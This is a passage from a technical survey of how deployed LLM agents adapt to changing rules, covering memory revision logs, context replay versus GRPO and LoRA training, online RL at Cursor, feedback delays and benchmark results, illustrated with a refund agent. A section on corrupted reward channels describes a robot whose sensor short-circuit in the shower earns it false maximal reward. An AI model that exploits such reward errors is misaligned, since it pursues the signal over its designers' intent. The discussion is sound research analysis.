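| Terminal tasks | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Software updates | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| User preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the gap between steps and chains as a sign that agents are unreliable when their environment keeps changing, but any measure that requires every step to succeed produces such a gap. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of terminal steps. If its successes were independent of each other, it would have completed about 10% of five-step chains, but it completed 31.8%. An agent that solves one version of a task is therefore much more likely than usual to solve the others. The 39.6% average also reflects how hard the tasks are, so it doesn't isolate the effect of change.

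Many of these changes are not silent either. Each terminal version has its own instructions, and nothing changes while the agent is working on it. In the software set, the agent gets a task description of what the new version should do. The preference set comes closest to silent change, because the agent must infer from passing remarks that a user's tastes have changed.

EvoMem keeps the agent's existing memory and adds a log of revisions. Whenever an update changes or overwrites something, the log records the old content, the new content, the reason and the evidence. The agent normally works from its latest memory, but it also retrieves log entries relevant to the current question. The refund agent's log might record that the limit fell from 200 to 100 euros after several rejections in Germany. If Spain then had a month without rejections, the agent could see from the log that the old rule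 had never failed there.

The improvement was small, averaging 1.5 percentage points for steps and 3.7 for chains. All eight models improved on the terminal tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the agent used for these tasks has no lasting memory, so the benefit may come from having any memory at all. The preference set offers a better comparison because its agent already had a memory. Adding the log there raised step accuracy by 1.7 points, and seven of the eight models improved. On the software tasks, two models did worse by more than 2 points.

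Still, the log may help agents preserve what already works. Across three models in the software set, the share of tasks in which the agent broke an existing function fell from 9.1% to 6.3%. But old versions can confuse an agent about which one is current. On questions about how a preference had changed, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 46.6% with EvoMem, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved history made the latest preference harder to identify. An old rule is therefore safer to keep if its entry states where and when it applied, so the agent does not have to guess whether it is still current.

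## Storing experience in context or in model weights

The agents in the migration, poker and sales tasks kept what they learned as text, which a harness can date, correct or delete. An operator can also train the agent on its experience, which changes its weights so that it behaves differently even with an empty context. The two methods differ in how many attempts the agent needs, how much it can store, and how easily the operator can undo a lesson when the rule behind it changes.

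### Replaying past attempts

Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California San Diego, tested a plain version of the context route, without summaries or search:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness saves the whole exchange, including the environment's replies and the final result.
2. The harness decides what to keep. One policy keeps the best attempt from each round of 16, even if it failed. Another keeps at most one attempt per task, and only if it succeeded.
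3. Before the next task, the harness puts the saved attempts into the prompt, oldest first.
4. Once they exceed about 76,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), the harness either drops the oldest attempts or stops adding new ones.

The context window can fill quickly. On bug reports for one code library, a harness that kept failures and dropped old attempts had room for about 6 of the 21 earlier tasks by the end, while one that stopped adding attempts had room for about 3.

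After a silent change, a harness that keeps only successes would leave the refund agent's rejected payment of 150 euros out of the prompt but keep the successful payments from before the change. If it also stopped adding attempts once the space was full, prompts in later sessions might never include evidence of the new limit. This combination had the highest average score of the four context policies in the study, where no rules changed.

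### Training an adapter on rewards

Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, so researchers often train a small adapter instead. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 32, $B$ is 4,096 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as $W$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so the operator can restore the original model by removing them.

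To train the adapter, Mirtaheri and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the research firm SemiAnalysis calls the open-source standard for reinforcement learning, meaning training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent makes several attempts at the same task with the same context and weights. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward:

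$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

Suppose the shop provides a test copy of its refund interface with the new 100-euro limit, and the agent handles the same 150-euro refund four times.

| Attempt | Method | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instant payment | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Instant payment | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Bank transfer | 1 | +0.75 |
| 4 | Instant payment | 0 | −0.25 |

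Training then makes the tokens of attempt 3 more likely and those of the other attempts less likely. Write $\rho$ for a token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the agent produced it. GRPO adjusts the adapter to increase the average over all tokens of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The limits here are the ones in the Apple study. Once a token from the successful attempt has become 28% more likely, or one from a failed attempt 20% less likely, moving it further brings no benefit. A single lucky attempt therefore has a limited effect.

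If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. This is a serious weakness after a sudden change. If the agent chooses a bank transfer for a 150-euro refund only 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including one, and the agent would need about 100 attempts on average before its first useful update. A model with a few rejections in its context could infer much sooner that the limit has changed.

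GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. The shop can't pay the same customer 16 times, so the agent would have to practise on a test copy of the interface, which would need updating whenever the real one changed.

### Learning from hindsight

An agent can learn from self-distillation even when all its attempts fail. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a version called SDPO, in which a copy of the model acts as the teacher. The teacher receives the agent's original task and a hint, which is a successful parallel attempt or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed one. The hint changes the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's.

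The teacher is a copy of the agent and is no more capable. After each update, its weights move 1% of the way towards the agent's. If the agent doesn't understand what a rejection implies, the teacher probably won't either, and training on the teacher's predictions could reinforce the misunderstanding.

### Comparing the two routes

The study, dated November 2026, used Qwen3.5-9B without its reasoning mode. It covered 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bug reports for the code library xarray, 21 file-management tasks in the simulated apps of AppWorld, 22 measurements in the text-based laboratory ScienceWorld, and 44 faulty queries for a financial database. The agents worked through each environment's tasks in five random orders. The scores come from the first 16 attempts at each task, under the score-then-update method.

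The table shows success rates averaged over the five orders. All rows with context use the policy that keeps one success per task and stops adding them when the space is full.

| | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
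| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone raised the mean far more than GRPO alone, although the two did about equally well on the database. The gain from combining them is less certain. With this policy, GRPO raised the mean in four of the five orders, but only by 2.2 points on average, and one order gained 6.7 points. The evidence is stronger across all four context policies, because GRPO raised the mean under each, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two further environments, each tested with one order.

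With self-distillation alone, the agent did slightly worse than with no adaptation, mainly because it submitted more wrong answers in AppWorld. Self-distillation used 48 attempts per task, compared with 32 for GRPO, but only three training steps per task instead of eight. The result is therefore stronger evidence about this training setup than about self-distillation in general.

To achieve these gains, the agent made 32 attempts at every task, or 3,488 in each pass through the four environments, whether it used context, GRPO or both. The context method saved only one or two attempts per task, but it could choose them from all 32. An agent that gets a single attempt at each task would have far fewer successes to save. In xarray, it would initially succeed at about one task in seven.

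### Shorter searches and skipped checks

Agents with past attempts in their context spent less time exploring their environments. In AppWorld, they almost stopped looking up how the apps' functions work. On the last ScienceWorld task in one task order, the agent with past attempts in context surveyed its surroundings about twice per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts. The agent trained with GRPO alone surveyed them five times per attempt and succeeded in 5 of 16.

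But the agents with context also skipped checks that depended on the task at hand. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a correction without running any queries first. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking while keeping general lookups low. The database agents at first stopped running queries, then resumed as training continued. In AppWorld, agents more often read the data after their last change, and in xarray they more often repeated a test after editing the code.

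A plausible explanation is that the model imitates the attempts in its context, including their shortcuts, while GRPO compares attempts by their results. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more likely. Mirtaheri and colleagues interpret their findings similarly, but did not test whether the checks caused the higher success rates.

Some of the examples suggest caution in crediting checks for an agent's success. In one task, four people had to split a bill of 119 dollars. An agent with context alone requested 31.25 dollars from each roommate and submitted at once. With GRPO added, the agent calculated the correct share of 29.75 dollars and read the requests back before submitting, but this check corrected nothing. The agent with GRPO succeeded in all 16 of its attempts at the task, compared with 10 of 16 for context alone. In a database task, the agent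 with context and GRPO always ran a query first and succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts, while the agent with context and self-distillation never ran one first and succeeded in 6.

### What changing rules would do to these results

No rules changed in these environments, so most of the lookups the agents dropped would only have returned information they already had. An agent might need those same lookups to discover a silent change. In the database migration described earlier, an agent that no longer inspected the tables could keep using the outdated price column. Storing experience in context could therefore make an agent more successful before a change but slower to detect the change when it happens.

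GRPO may not solve this problem. It restored checks on the current answer, but not the lookups that would show whether the environment had changed. Those lookups don't improve the agent's results while the environment stays the same, so training gives no added reward for them.

In the study's closest test to a change of rules, the researchers moved trained agents to a different environment. Past attempts from each of the other three environments raised success in xarray but lowered it in AppWorld. Adapters alone had mixed effects. The researchers kept memory and weights fixed, so the test measures whether old experience helps or harms at first, but not how fast an agent recovers.

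They also took agents that had used both a memory and an adapter, removed one or the other, and retested them on tasks they had already seen. In xarray, one agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the memory. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. An adapter trained alongside a memory of past attempts may come to depend on that memory, so an operator who clears it after a rule change may also need to remove the adapter. This evidence comes from only one task order.

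It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Larger models may learn more from the same context, which would favour storing experience there. They may also skip checks less often, which would leave GRPO less to correct. The advantage of context over weights therefore seems more likely to carry over than the extra gain from combining them. Context also has an advantage when rules change, because new evidence can affect the next attempt as long as the harness keeps recent failures.

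### Exploring before the first task

In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents gathered experience by exploring unfamiliar websites before any user gave them a task. A language model invented ten users for each site, such as a newcomer who tries to search for flights without choosing a date. An agent acted out each one and wrote down what every action did, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removed trivial and repeated notes, and the harness put the rest into the context for later tasks.

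With these notes, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 2% to 23% on the 48 tasks in the WebArena benchmark that involve more than one website. That is about 11 tasks instead of 1, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The agent can reuse the notes on all later tasks, which makes the method attractive for a stable site. If the site changes, the notes become outdated, and the agent needs some reason to explore again.

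Chen and colleagues also tested a very small form of training. They added one adjustable vector $\delta$ to the model's last internal representation $H$, just before the output matrix $W_{\text{LM}}$ turns it into scores for the next token:

$$\text{scores} = (H + \delta)\,W_{\text{LM}}^{\top}.$$

At each step, a single training update adjusts the vector $\delta$ so that the model better predicts the text in its context. If a page labels its button "Go", the update makes the model favor "Go" over the more common "Search". The method needs no rewards, and $\delta$ returns to zero at the start of each episode, so outdated adjustments don't carry over. The update can help an agent adopt a renamed field, but it is unlikely to reveal a new refund limit that appears nowhere in the text.

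### Training during a single task

In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou trained a LoRA adapter while the agent was still working on a task. Every five steps, the adapter learns to predict recent text from the same task, which may be the agent's own messages, the environment's replies or a summary of progress. The harness discards the adapter when the task ends.

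This can go badly wrong when the agent is stuck. If the refund agent keeps retrying a rejected payment and trains on its own messages, each update makes another retry more likely. To weaken this loop, Wang and colleagues gave repeated text less influence. If a sequence of three tokens has appeared $f$ times in earlier updates, its tokens receive the weight

$$w = \max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f}\right).$$

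A phrase that has already appeared four times counts only a fifth as much as a new one. If a message from the agent contains both the familiar plan and a new error code, the agent still learns fully from the error code.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 50.7% to 55.7% when the agent trained on its own messages. Without the weighting, the rate was 53.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. Running the agents took 1.9 times as long. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps models stay on course in tasks they can already do and teaches them few new abilities.

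One of their comparisons seems to contradict the Apple study. Training on the progress summaries gave a success rate of 54.3% on ALFWorld, while putting the same summaries into the context gave 49.3%, slightly less than not using them at all. The summaries probably didn't help in context because a summary of the current task repeats what is already there, whereas past attempts at other tasks add new information. The result is therefore only weak evidence that experience from earlier tasks is better stored in weights.

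### Forgetting caused by weight updates

An adapter that an agent keeps from task to task can lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, measured this loss using SEAL. In this method, the model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications, and trains an adapter on that material. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer training process rewards the material that leads to the best answers, so the model learns to write more useful material.

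Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a passage before any training, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when the model also trained on material it had written itself, and to 47.0% after it learned how to write that material. Accuracy was lower, at 43.8%, when the model trained on 200 passages together, which Zweiger and colleagues attribute to updates interfering with each other.

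The model was then trained on one passage after another and retested on the earlier ones each time. Its performance on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The training included no protection against forgetting, so the test shows what happens by default, not the best that training can achieve.

Forgetting caused by an adapter update is harder to trace than forgetting caused by running out of space in the context. A harness can identify which old attempt it has dropped and restore it. Each of an adapter's weights contributes to many behaviours, so nobody can look up which facts an update has damaged. Retesting old abilities after each update would reveal some of the damage, but only in the abilities the operator thought to test.

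An outdated lesson is also harder to correct in weights than in context. The refund agent can delete a note about the 200-euro limit in one step. If the limit is stored in an adapter along with hundreds of other lessons, the operator can either train the agent on the new limit, which may damage the other lessons, or restore an older copy of the adapter and lose everything learned since.

SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test each piece of training material, because the model has to train on it and then answer questions. The rewards require questions with known answers, which a deployed agent often doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues also found GRPO unstable for this purpose and instead trained the model to imitate its most successful material. GRPO's good results in the Apple study may therefore not extend to every kind of weight update.

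### Updating a product from its users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on live use. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the training of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

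$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its model and collect data for the next training step. It has to repeat this cycle because the training method requires users' reactions to the current version, and reactions to an older one can lead to wrong updates. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

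*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's programming agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how fast Composer adapts when a requirement changes.

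Although five hours is fast for a model release, it is slow for an agent facing a new rule. At one refund a minute, the refund agent would handle 300 requests in that time and have about 120 fewer refunds accepted, while a CUSUM detector would raise the alarm after about 14 requests. Cursor's updates also combine reactions from very many users, so a rule change at only one company would barely affect the average. However, Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

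Under the definition used here, users correct the model when they reject a suggestion or complain about an edit, even if they don't intend to train it. Whether an edit stays in the code is a less direct signal, but it still depends on a person's judgement of the agent's work. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source reconstruction of Cursor's approach, calls that approach "a direct human-to-model reinforcement learning loop". Cursor's results are therefore evidence that a company can update a deployed model's weights several times a day, but not that the model can adapt without human correction.

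## The price and pace of feedback in real use

The detection delays worked out earlier are measured in requests, so their length in days depends on how often customers send them. Suppose the shop gets ten requests a day from which the agent can learn something. The 14 requests that a detector needs when acceptance falls from 90% to 50% then take about a day and a half, and the 156 for a fall to 80% take about 16 days. A faster model that handles each refund in 30 seconds instead of a minute shortens the wait for the 14 requests by only seven minutes. Watching refunds between 100 and 200 euros separately, which halves the number of requests needed, shortens it by about 17 hours.

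### Late, rare and unclear results

Suppose the interface accepts every payment at once, but the bank reverses those above the new limit a week later. If the agent needs $n$ results, makes $r$ requests a day and waits $d$ days for each result, it makes $n + rd$ requests before it can react. With $n = 14$, $r = 10$ and $d = 7$, that is 84 requests, and the shop loses more than 30 successful refunds instead of about 5. The agent still needs the same number of results to learn the new limit as it did without the delay.

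Feedback is sparse when most actions give no usable result. A small shop might get only one refund request between 100 and 200 euros a week. If the agent needs three rejections in a row in that range to detect the new limit, detection takes three weeks. Handling more small refunds doesn't shorten this, because they succeed under both limits.

Ambiguous feedback arrives promptly but has several possible explanations. Suppose the shop starts requiring an order number on the same day it lowers the limit, and the interface returns "rejected" when either rule is broken. After an 80-euro refund fails, the agent adds the order number and switches to bank transfer. The refund goes through, but only the order number was necessary. If the agent doesn't find that out, it may keep sending small refunds by bank transfer and make customers wait a week unnecessarily.

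### Which action caused the failure

When a result comes at the end of a long task, the agent also has to work out which of its actions to change, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a refund takes 12 steps, such as finding the order, converting the currency and choosing the account, and the bank rejects the payment a week later. If exactly one step was wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, finding it takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, so the agent needs at least four more results to be sure of finding it.

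An agent can find the one faulty step in a 12-step job with four tests if it can repeat the job with some steps replaced by versions known to be correct. If it replaces half the remaining suspect steps each time and waits a week for the bank's answer, the search takes four weeks. The agent can also run all four tests at once. It numbers the steps from 1 to 12 in binary and, in each test, replaces the steps that have a 1 in a particular position, using a different position each time. After one week, the passes and failures give the faulty step's number in binary.

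Training on rewards has the same problem. GRPO gives every token of a failed attempt the same advantage, so it makes the 11 correct steps less likely along with the wrong one. Training separates the correct steps from the wrong one only over many attempts, as the correct steps also appear in successful ones.

More detailed feedback can narrow an agent's search for improvements. In a case from *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance published in July 2026, a GPT-5.5 agent had 12 hours to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. The judge scored five components separately. When broad changes stopped helping, these scores showed that the largest gap was in the motion of the two black holes. The agent raised that component from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour, using 17 submissions. The component counts for 30% of the total, so its gain explains the whole rise in the total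 score from 52.3 to 59.7. Over the full run, only 27 of 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. No comparison run gave the agent only the total score, so it is unclear how much time the component scores saved.

### The cost of rereading the past

An agent that keeps its full history pays to read it again each time. If each episode adds $\ell = 5{,}000$ tokens, the agent reads 5,000 tokens in the first episode and 500,000 in the hundredth. Over $n = 100$ episodes, that comes to

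$$\ell\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} = 5{,}000 \times 5{,}050 \approx 25 \text{ million tokens}.$$

Doubling the number of episodes quadruples the number of tokens processed. The calculation assumes the agent reads its context once per episode, but an agent normally rereads it after every tool call. With ten calls per episode, the total is closer to 250 million tokens.

Model providers often cache the processed form of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Compaction shortens the prompt by replacing a long history with a summary. The table assumes that a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, and that the harness cuts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000.

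| | Tokens read in 100 episodes | Cost, in tokens at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25 million | 25 million |
| Full history with caching | 25 million | 3 million |
| Compaction | 6 million | 6 million |
| Compaction with caching | 6 million | 1.1 million |

With caching alone, the bill still grows with the square of the number of episodes. With compaction, it grows in proportion to them.

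Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If the harness corrects the note about the 200-euro limit near the start, the provider charges full price for everything after it, so adding the correction at the end is cheaper. Providers also delete cached text after a while. With ten requests a day, hours may pass between refunds, and the discount may be gone before the next one.

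Compaction can lose information the agent needs. *EdgeBench* compared Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks. The agent with the larger window, which needs less compaction, scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though both agents could keep notes and files outside the context.

Starting again from good notes may be nearly as effective as continuing one long session. In another test, the harness repeatedly restarted the agent with an empty context, the same files and a progress report to read and update. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 on 14 tasks this way, compared with 42.6 in one continuing session, though scores on individual tasks rose or fell by up to 24 points.

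### What agents gain from twelve hours of feedback

*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can run their own tests freely and submit work to a separate judge, which may queue submissions or impose a wait between them. Five models had 12 hours per task and made three runs each. Some longer runs lasted 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. The scores below are averages of the best result so far.

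| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

On single tasks, as ByteDance's summary of *EdgeBench* describes, some agents improve steadily, some level off early and others make no progress for hours before a breakthrough. The average over all 402 runs of a model is much smoother and closely follows a log-sigmoid curve,

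$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which the score reaches half of it, and $\beta$ the steepness. A curve through the three Opus figures in the table has a ceiling of about 55 and reaches half of it after about 47 minutes. If it continued to hold, another 12 hours would add only about 2 points.

The researchers explain the shape of the curve by assuming that each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others. Progress per unit of logarithmic time is then proportional to the share solved times the share remaining, which produces this curve.

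The close fit, with an average $R^2$ of 0.998, is weak evidence for the explanation because an average of hundreds of best-so-far scores can only rise and is bound to be smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, and the researchers acknowledge that the data cannot be used to distinguish between the curves. Forecasts are a better test. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the later scores to within about one point, although the scores had only a few points left to gain.

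The curve is of limited use for predicting how fast the refund agent will recover, because it describes an average over many tasks and counts only the best attempt so far, whereas every failed refund affects a customer. Fixed feedback delays, daily data updates and results that arrive in batches are also normal for a deployed agent, and the researchers warn that these conditions may break the relation.

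Having many tries does not fully explain the rise in scores. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore added 6.9 points over fresh starts with the same total time, though part of this gain may come from unfinished work that the continuous run could build on rather than from lessons about the task.

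Newer models also improve their scores more in the same time. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models had similar first scores and measured the improvement over two hours. That improvement rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and among leading models it has been doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of the later models' submissions improved the score. This part of the progress should carry over to the refund agent, which can't get feedback faster by submitting more often.

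### The value of one more submission

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents gain from a second attempt with feedback. The benchmark has 120 tasks written by professionals, each a sequence of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and finally writes the error notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures. An automatic grader checks an average of 27 requirements per assignment and passes only work that meets all of them.

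In the first trial, the agent has one submission per level. In the second, it may revise failed work once, after being told the category of the failed requirement but not the requirement itself. If these categories match the sections of the checklist, each covers about six requirements at the fifth level, so the agent still has to work out which requirement it failed.

Across 17 combinations of harness and model, the share of levels passed rose by a median of 5.33 percentage points. Some of the results were:

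| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.17% | 47.67% | 33 → 59 | 411 → 721 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.00% | 40.17% | 19 → 37 | 221 → 506 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.83% | 33.17% | 19 → 20 | 73 → 83 |
| Hermes-Agent, Hy3 | 20.33% | 27.33% | 36 → 80 | 8 → 16 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.33% | 10.00% | 25 → 33 | 32 → 48 |

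Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 47.67%, and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. Its 33 additional levels cost about $9 each, while Terra's 32 cost about $0.30 each. These prices cover everything that changed between the two runs, including work on later levels that the agent reached only in the second run.

The design doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra submission. A second try without any hint would probably have rescued some levels too. DeepSeek's decline with OpenClaw suggests that the results also vary by chance, since a second try should not make an agent worse. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, but with 27 requirements per level, even rare grading errors could cause sound work to fail.

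The agents kept their memory from task to task in both trials, and no control run cleared it. The 5.33 points therefore don't measure the gain from accumulated experience. In a separate comparison with the same harness, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.67% of levels in the second trial and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.67%, so the trend in *EdgeBench* doesn't mean that each new release adapts better.

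### Cheaper sources of information

The refund agent could avoid most of its wait if the interface let it look up the current limit. Such a read-only query moves no money and doesn't depend on when customers ask for refunds. How often should the agent use it? Let $c$ be the cost of a query, $\rho$ the probability of a change at each request, and $L$ the loss per request while the agent follows the old rule. If it checks every $n$ requests, its average cost per request is about

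$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{\rho L n}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad n^{\star} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\rho L}}.$$

Suppose a query costs a hundredth as much as a lost refund and the limit changes once in 1,000 requests. With $L = 0.4$, the agent should query the limit about every seven requests. Queries and losses together then cost as much as about 2.8 lost refunds per 1,000 requests, compared with about 5 if the agent learns of the change only from rejections. The query has to return the limit that the interface enforces, because documentation may be outdated.

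Simulated trials let an agent practise without affecting customers. This helped GPT-4.1 considerably in the website experiment described earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds practice into its test with the game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which an agent normally plays ten times and only the last two games count. But practice helps only as far as the simulation matches the real environment. In *EdgeBench*, weaker agents often relied too heavily on their own local tests. An agent that practised on a copy of the refund interface with the old limit would learn how to handle rejections, but not that the limit is now 100 euros.

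Deliberate tests can resolve ambiguous feedback. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes that an agent change one factor at a time and compare the results. In the shop with two new rules, the agent would request one refund of 80 euros without an order number and one of 150 euros with it. If the interface made no random errors, the first reply would show whether refunds now require an order number, and the second whether the limit has fallen. Two requests would be enough, but each rejection would delay a real customer's refund.

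If a test has no visible effect, Su suggests observing for longer or over a wider area. An agent that checked for reversed payments after one day would find none in the shop where the bank takes a week. But at ten refunds a day, the results of about 70 other requests would also arrive during a week's wait, so the agent has to record which result belongs to which test.

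## Feedback that does not match the real requirement

Late or noisy feedback slows the refund agent down, but the agent still finds the right limit if it gathers enough results. Gathering more results doesn't help when they don't depend on the requirement. For example, the shop's new policy might forbid instant refunds above 100 euros while the interface still accepts them up to 200.

### Why more trials don't help

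Let $r$ and $r'$ be two possible requirements, and let $x_t$ be the reply to action $a_t$. After $n$ trials, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them as

$$\frac{P(r \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(r' \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(r')}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t \mid a_t, r)}{P(x_t \mid a_t, r')}.$$

If the chance of each reply to each action is the same under both requirements, every reply multiplies the odds by 1, so they never change. An agent that gave the new policy a probability of 1% before its first refund should still give it 1% after a million. Neither exploration nor a more capable model helps, because no action the agent could try would produce a reply with information about which requirement applies.

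The losses therefore keep growing. Suppose a forbidden payment and a needless week's wait each count as a loss of 1, and the agent pays a share $p$ of the refunds between 100 and 200 euros instantly. Its average loss per refund is $p$ if the new policy exists and $1-p$ if it doesn't. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, however long the agent works. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) gives a game of this form as an example of a "hopeless" game. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), the worst-case regret over $n$ trials grows in proportion to $n$ in hopeless games, but at most like $n^{2/3}$ in learnable ones.

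Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a similar result for agents whose observed rewards may be false. For every possible world, they construct a mirror world in which each true reward $R$ becomes $1-R$ and the errors change to match, so that the agent observes the same rewards. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. In their example, a robot gets the maximum observed reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. From its rewards alone, the robot can't rule out that the shower really is that good and that its reward for baking cakes is false.

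The proof allows errors of any kind, so it shows that agents need some assumption about their feedback, not that they must fail. Everitt and colleagues get better results by assuming, for instance, that the designers have protected certain situations from false rewards and that false rewards occur in only a limited number of others.

### Evidence from outside the interface

Accepted payments don't show the refund agent which policy is in force, so it needs evidence that depends on the policy itself, such as the shop's policy document. Suppose such documents state the right limit 90% of the time and the other limit 10% of the time. Reading "100 euros" then multiplies the odds of the new policy by nine, which raises a probability of 1% to about 8%. That is enough to justify switching to bank transfers if a forbidden payment does 20 times as much harm as a needless wait. An accounting report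 that lists recent payments as violations would raise the probability further.

The agent also has to understand that the document takes precedence over the interface, because the software may accept a refund that the shop forbids. Su's method for discovering feedback assumes that every action leaves an observable change. A refund does leave one, since money moves from one account to another, but the change is the same whether or not the shop permits the refund. The agent therefore learns only that the payment went through.

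Sometimes the agent can accept a penalty to get information. In another game from *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, a spam filter may decline to classify an email, which incurs a fixed penalty but gives it useful feedback. Even when this penalty is larger than that of guessing at random, the filter can keep its regret to the order of $n^{2/3}$. The refund agent could hold back a doubtful payment and ask the accounts department, but the answer would count as human correction as defined here.

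### Three kinds of mismatch

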